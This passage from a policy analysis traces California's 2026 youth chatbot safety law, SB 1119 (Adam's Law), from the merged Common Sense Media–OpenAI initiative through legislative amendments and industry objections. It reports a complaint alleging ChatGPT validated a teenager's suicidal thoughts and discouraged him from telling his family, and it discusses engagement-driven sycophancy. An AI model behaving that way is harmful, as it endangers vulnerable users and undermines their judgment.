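The group defended the merger by arguing that one strong measure was better than two competing ones. Common Sense Media (2026) called the result the most comprehensive youth AI safety effort in the nation, and in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Child Safety Group Back Compromise California Measure* (2026), Steyer called it the strongest such measure in the country's history. The practical reasons for merging were better than these slogans. Two rival measures on one ballot could have confused voters, and if both had passed, the one with more votes would have prevailed wherever they conflicted. The group would also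 have been campaigning against one of the richest companies in the industry. But these reasons don't explain why families should have lost the right to sue.

No statement by Weiss about the agreement has surfaced. The closest is the 2026 report, which describes the merged initiative as a compromise that could lead to a more comprehensive approach to AI safety. The same report recommends giving victims and their guardians "multiple avenues for redress," which the initiative did not provide. Weiss and his co-authors don't address the difference.

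The group's Youth AI Safety Institute calls itself independent, though it has company-linked funding. It has given Google's AI search features an "unacceptable risk" rating, so it is willing to criticize a large company in public, but one harsh rating can't show whether funders get easier treatment.

In February 2026 the initiative's backers agreed to defer it and work with legislators on a bill. The initiative was still on hold on 1 July, after the deadline to qualify for that November's ballot, so Californians never voted on it.

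### The return to the legislature

Two matching bills replaced the initiative. Bauer-Kahan and Buffy Wicks, another Democratic assemblymember, carried AB 2023, and Padilla carried SB 1119 in the Senate. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), an official analysis for a hearing on 1 July, says both bills built on the initiative's framework. It also shows that Common Sense Media had a smaller formal role than in 2025, as one of ten organizations listed in support of SB 1119, which the legislators sponsored themselves.

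Steyer spoke for Common Sense Media when the legislators announced their proposals (*Statement on New Legislation in California to Protect Kids*, 2026) and again when the Assembly passed AB 2023 in May (*Statement on California Assembly Passage of AB 2023*, 2026). No 2026 testimony or interview by Weiss on either bill has been found. He may have worked on them out of public view, as his job would suggest.

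SB 1119 became the main bill, with Wicks and Bauer-Kahan joining Padilla as authors. It passed on 31 August, by 39 to 0 in the Senate and 64 to 4 in the Assembly. It is unclear what happened to AB 2023 after it reached the Senate, but most of its contents were in SB 1119.

The bill is named Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025. A legal complaint over his death alleges that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from seeking his family's help. His mother attended the ceremony on 10 September where Newsom signed the bill and a dozen other children's online safety bills, according to *Newsom signed 13 new laws to protect kids from technology* (Wiener, 2026).

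The bill changed considerably over the summer. The table compares the June draft with the summary in *A Victory for Children*, which Senator Steve Padilla's office published when the bill passed. Because a press release is a simplified account, some of the smaller differences may be only in the wording.

| Subject | June draft | Authors' summary on passage |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments | Every year | Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot |
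| Alerts to parents | Within 12 hours, if a linked account shows a substantial risk of serious harm | If there is a credible threat of imminent self-harm, or the company knows that the child has self-harmed |
| Memory of past chats | Company deletes chats within 48 hours unless a parent agrees otherwise | Default limits that only a parent can change |
| Flattery | No "excessively sycophantic" replies | Liability for not taking reasonable measures against excessive praise or flattery |
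| Lawsuits by families | For any violation that causes a child actual harm | For violations of the rules on crisis referrals, alerts to parents, default settings and harmful replies |

The law also requires age assurance, independent audits and limits on targeted advertising. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) say in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* that no other state makes companion chatbot companies assess the risks to children and submit to child safety audits.

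Padilla's office traces SB 1119's rules on harmful replies to AB 1064, which would have kept minors from using any chatbot that was foreseeably capable of harm. SB 1119 instead lets minors use such chatbots but makes the company liable if it fails to take reasonable measures against that harm. This is much closer to what Newsom asked for in his veto message, but it doesn't provide the certainty Weiss wanted, since a company can take reasonable measures and still produce a chatbot that sometimes harms a child.

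But the law lets families sue, which makes it stronger than the initiative on the point that mattered most to its critics. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom*, citing Politico, reports that amendments three days before the final vote narrowed the situations in which families could sue. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had tried to speak to Newsom about the legislation that week. A person familiar with the matter denied that the two spoke directly, and there is no public evidence that OpenAI obtained the changes.

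OpenAI endorsed the bill on the day it passed. In the company's statement, *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety*, O'Leary (2026) linked this support to the company's work on the initiative. That helps Common Sense Media's case for the agreement, since a company whose lobbyists had fought AB 1064 was now backing audits and a law that let families sue. But OpenAI also had less to lose by then, because two weeks earlier it had launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with many of the protections the bill required. O'Leary also welcomed the effort to preserve responsible uses of ChatGPT's memory, which the June draft would have switched off by default.

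### Objections to the new law

Most of the industry wanted changes. TechNet and a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the June draft unless legislators amended it. Some of their complaints were about cost and duplication. TechNet argued that SB 243 had barely taken effect and nobody yet knew whether it worked. Companies would have to follow two sets of rules for reminders and crisis protocols, and could face overlapping lawsuits over a single conversation. These were fair points about drafting, and the final law deals with some of them by amending SB 243 instead of adding a separate set of rules.

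The breadth of the law is harder to fix. California's definition of a companion chatbot covers any system that gives humanlike replies, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over time, with a few exceptions such as customer service bots. General assistants like ChatGPT and Gemini can qualify. The June draft limited children by default to one hour per conversation and two hours a day, and TechNet objected that such rules would also apply to a 17-year-old using an assistant for schoolwork. A narrower definition would spare that student the limits, but it would also exclude ChatGPT, the general assistant at issue in the Raine case.

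The ban on "excessively sycophantic" replies drew the sharpest criticism. The draft defined sycophancy as validating a user's preferences mainly to increase engagement, and called it excessive when it was likely to impair the user's autonomy or judgment. The American Innovators Network, which represents start-ups, said this was too vague to follow and might violate the First Amendment. For example, a court would have trouble telling whether a chatbot's praise for a teenager's poem was meant to encourage the writer or to keep them using the product. The committee's own staff suggested clarifying the definition.

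The staff argued more generally that a state can restrict an AI system operating on its own because the system has no free speech rights. They relied on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who also warns that restricting AI speech can violate the rights of the people who use it. The staff's argument is incomplete because teenagers have some right to receive information. It is strongest for the most extreme content, such as encouragement to self-harm, and weaker for flattery.

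Some child safety groups thought the June draft was too weak. The Children's Advocacy Institute at the University of San Diego and Parent Collective wanted the bill to include parts of New York's S.9051, which builds on AB 1064. A teachers' union asked for a clear ban on programming chatbots to simulate friendship or affection with children. According to the committee's list, Common Sense Media supported the California bill without asking for such changes, although Weiss's 2026 report had specifically praised the New York approach.

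The audits won't test any of this for some time. The June draft gave the attorney general until January 2028 to write the audit rules, and companies would not have had to begin audits until 180 days after that.
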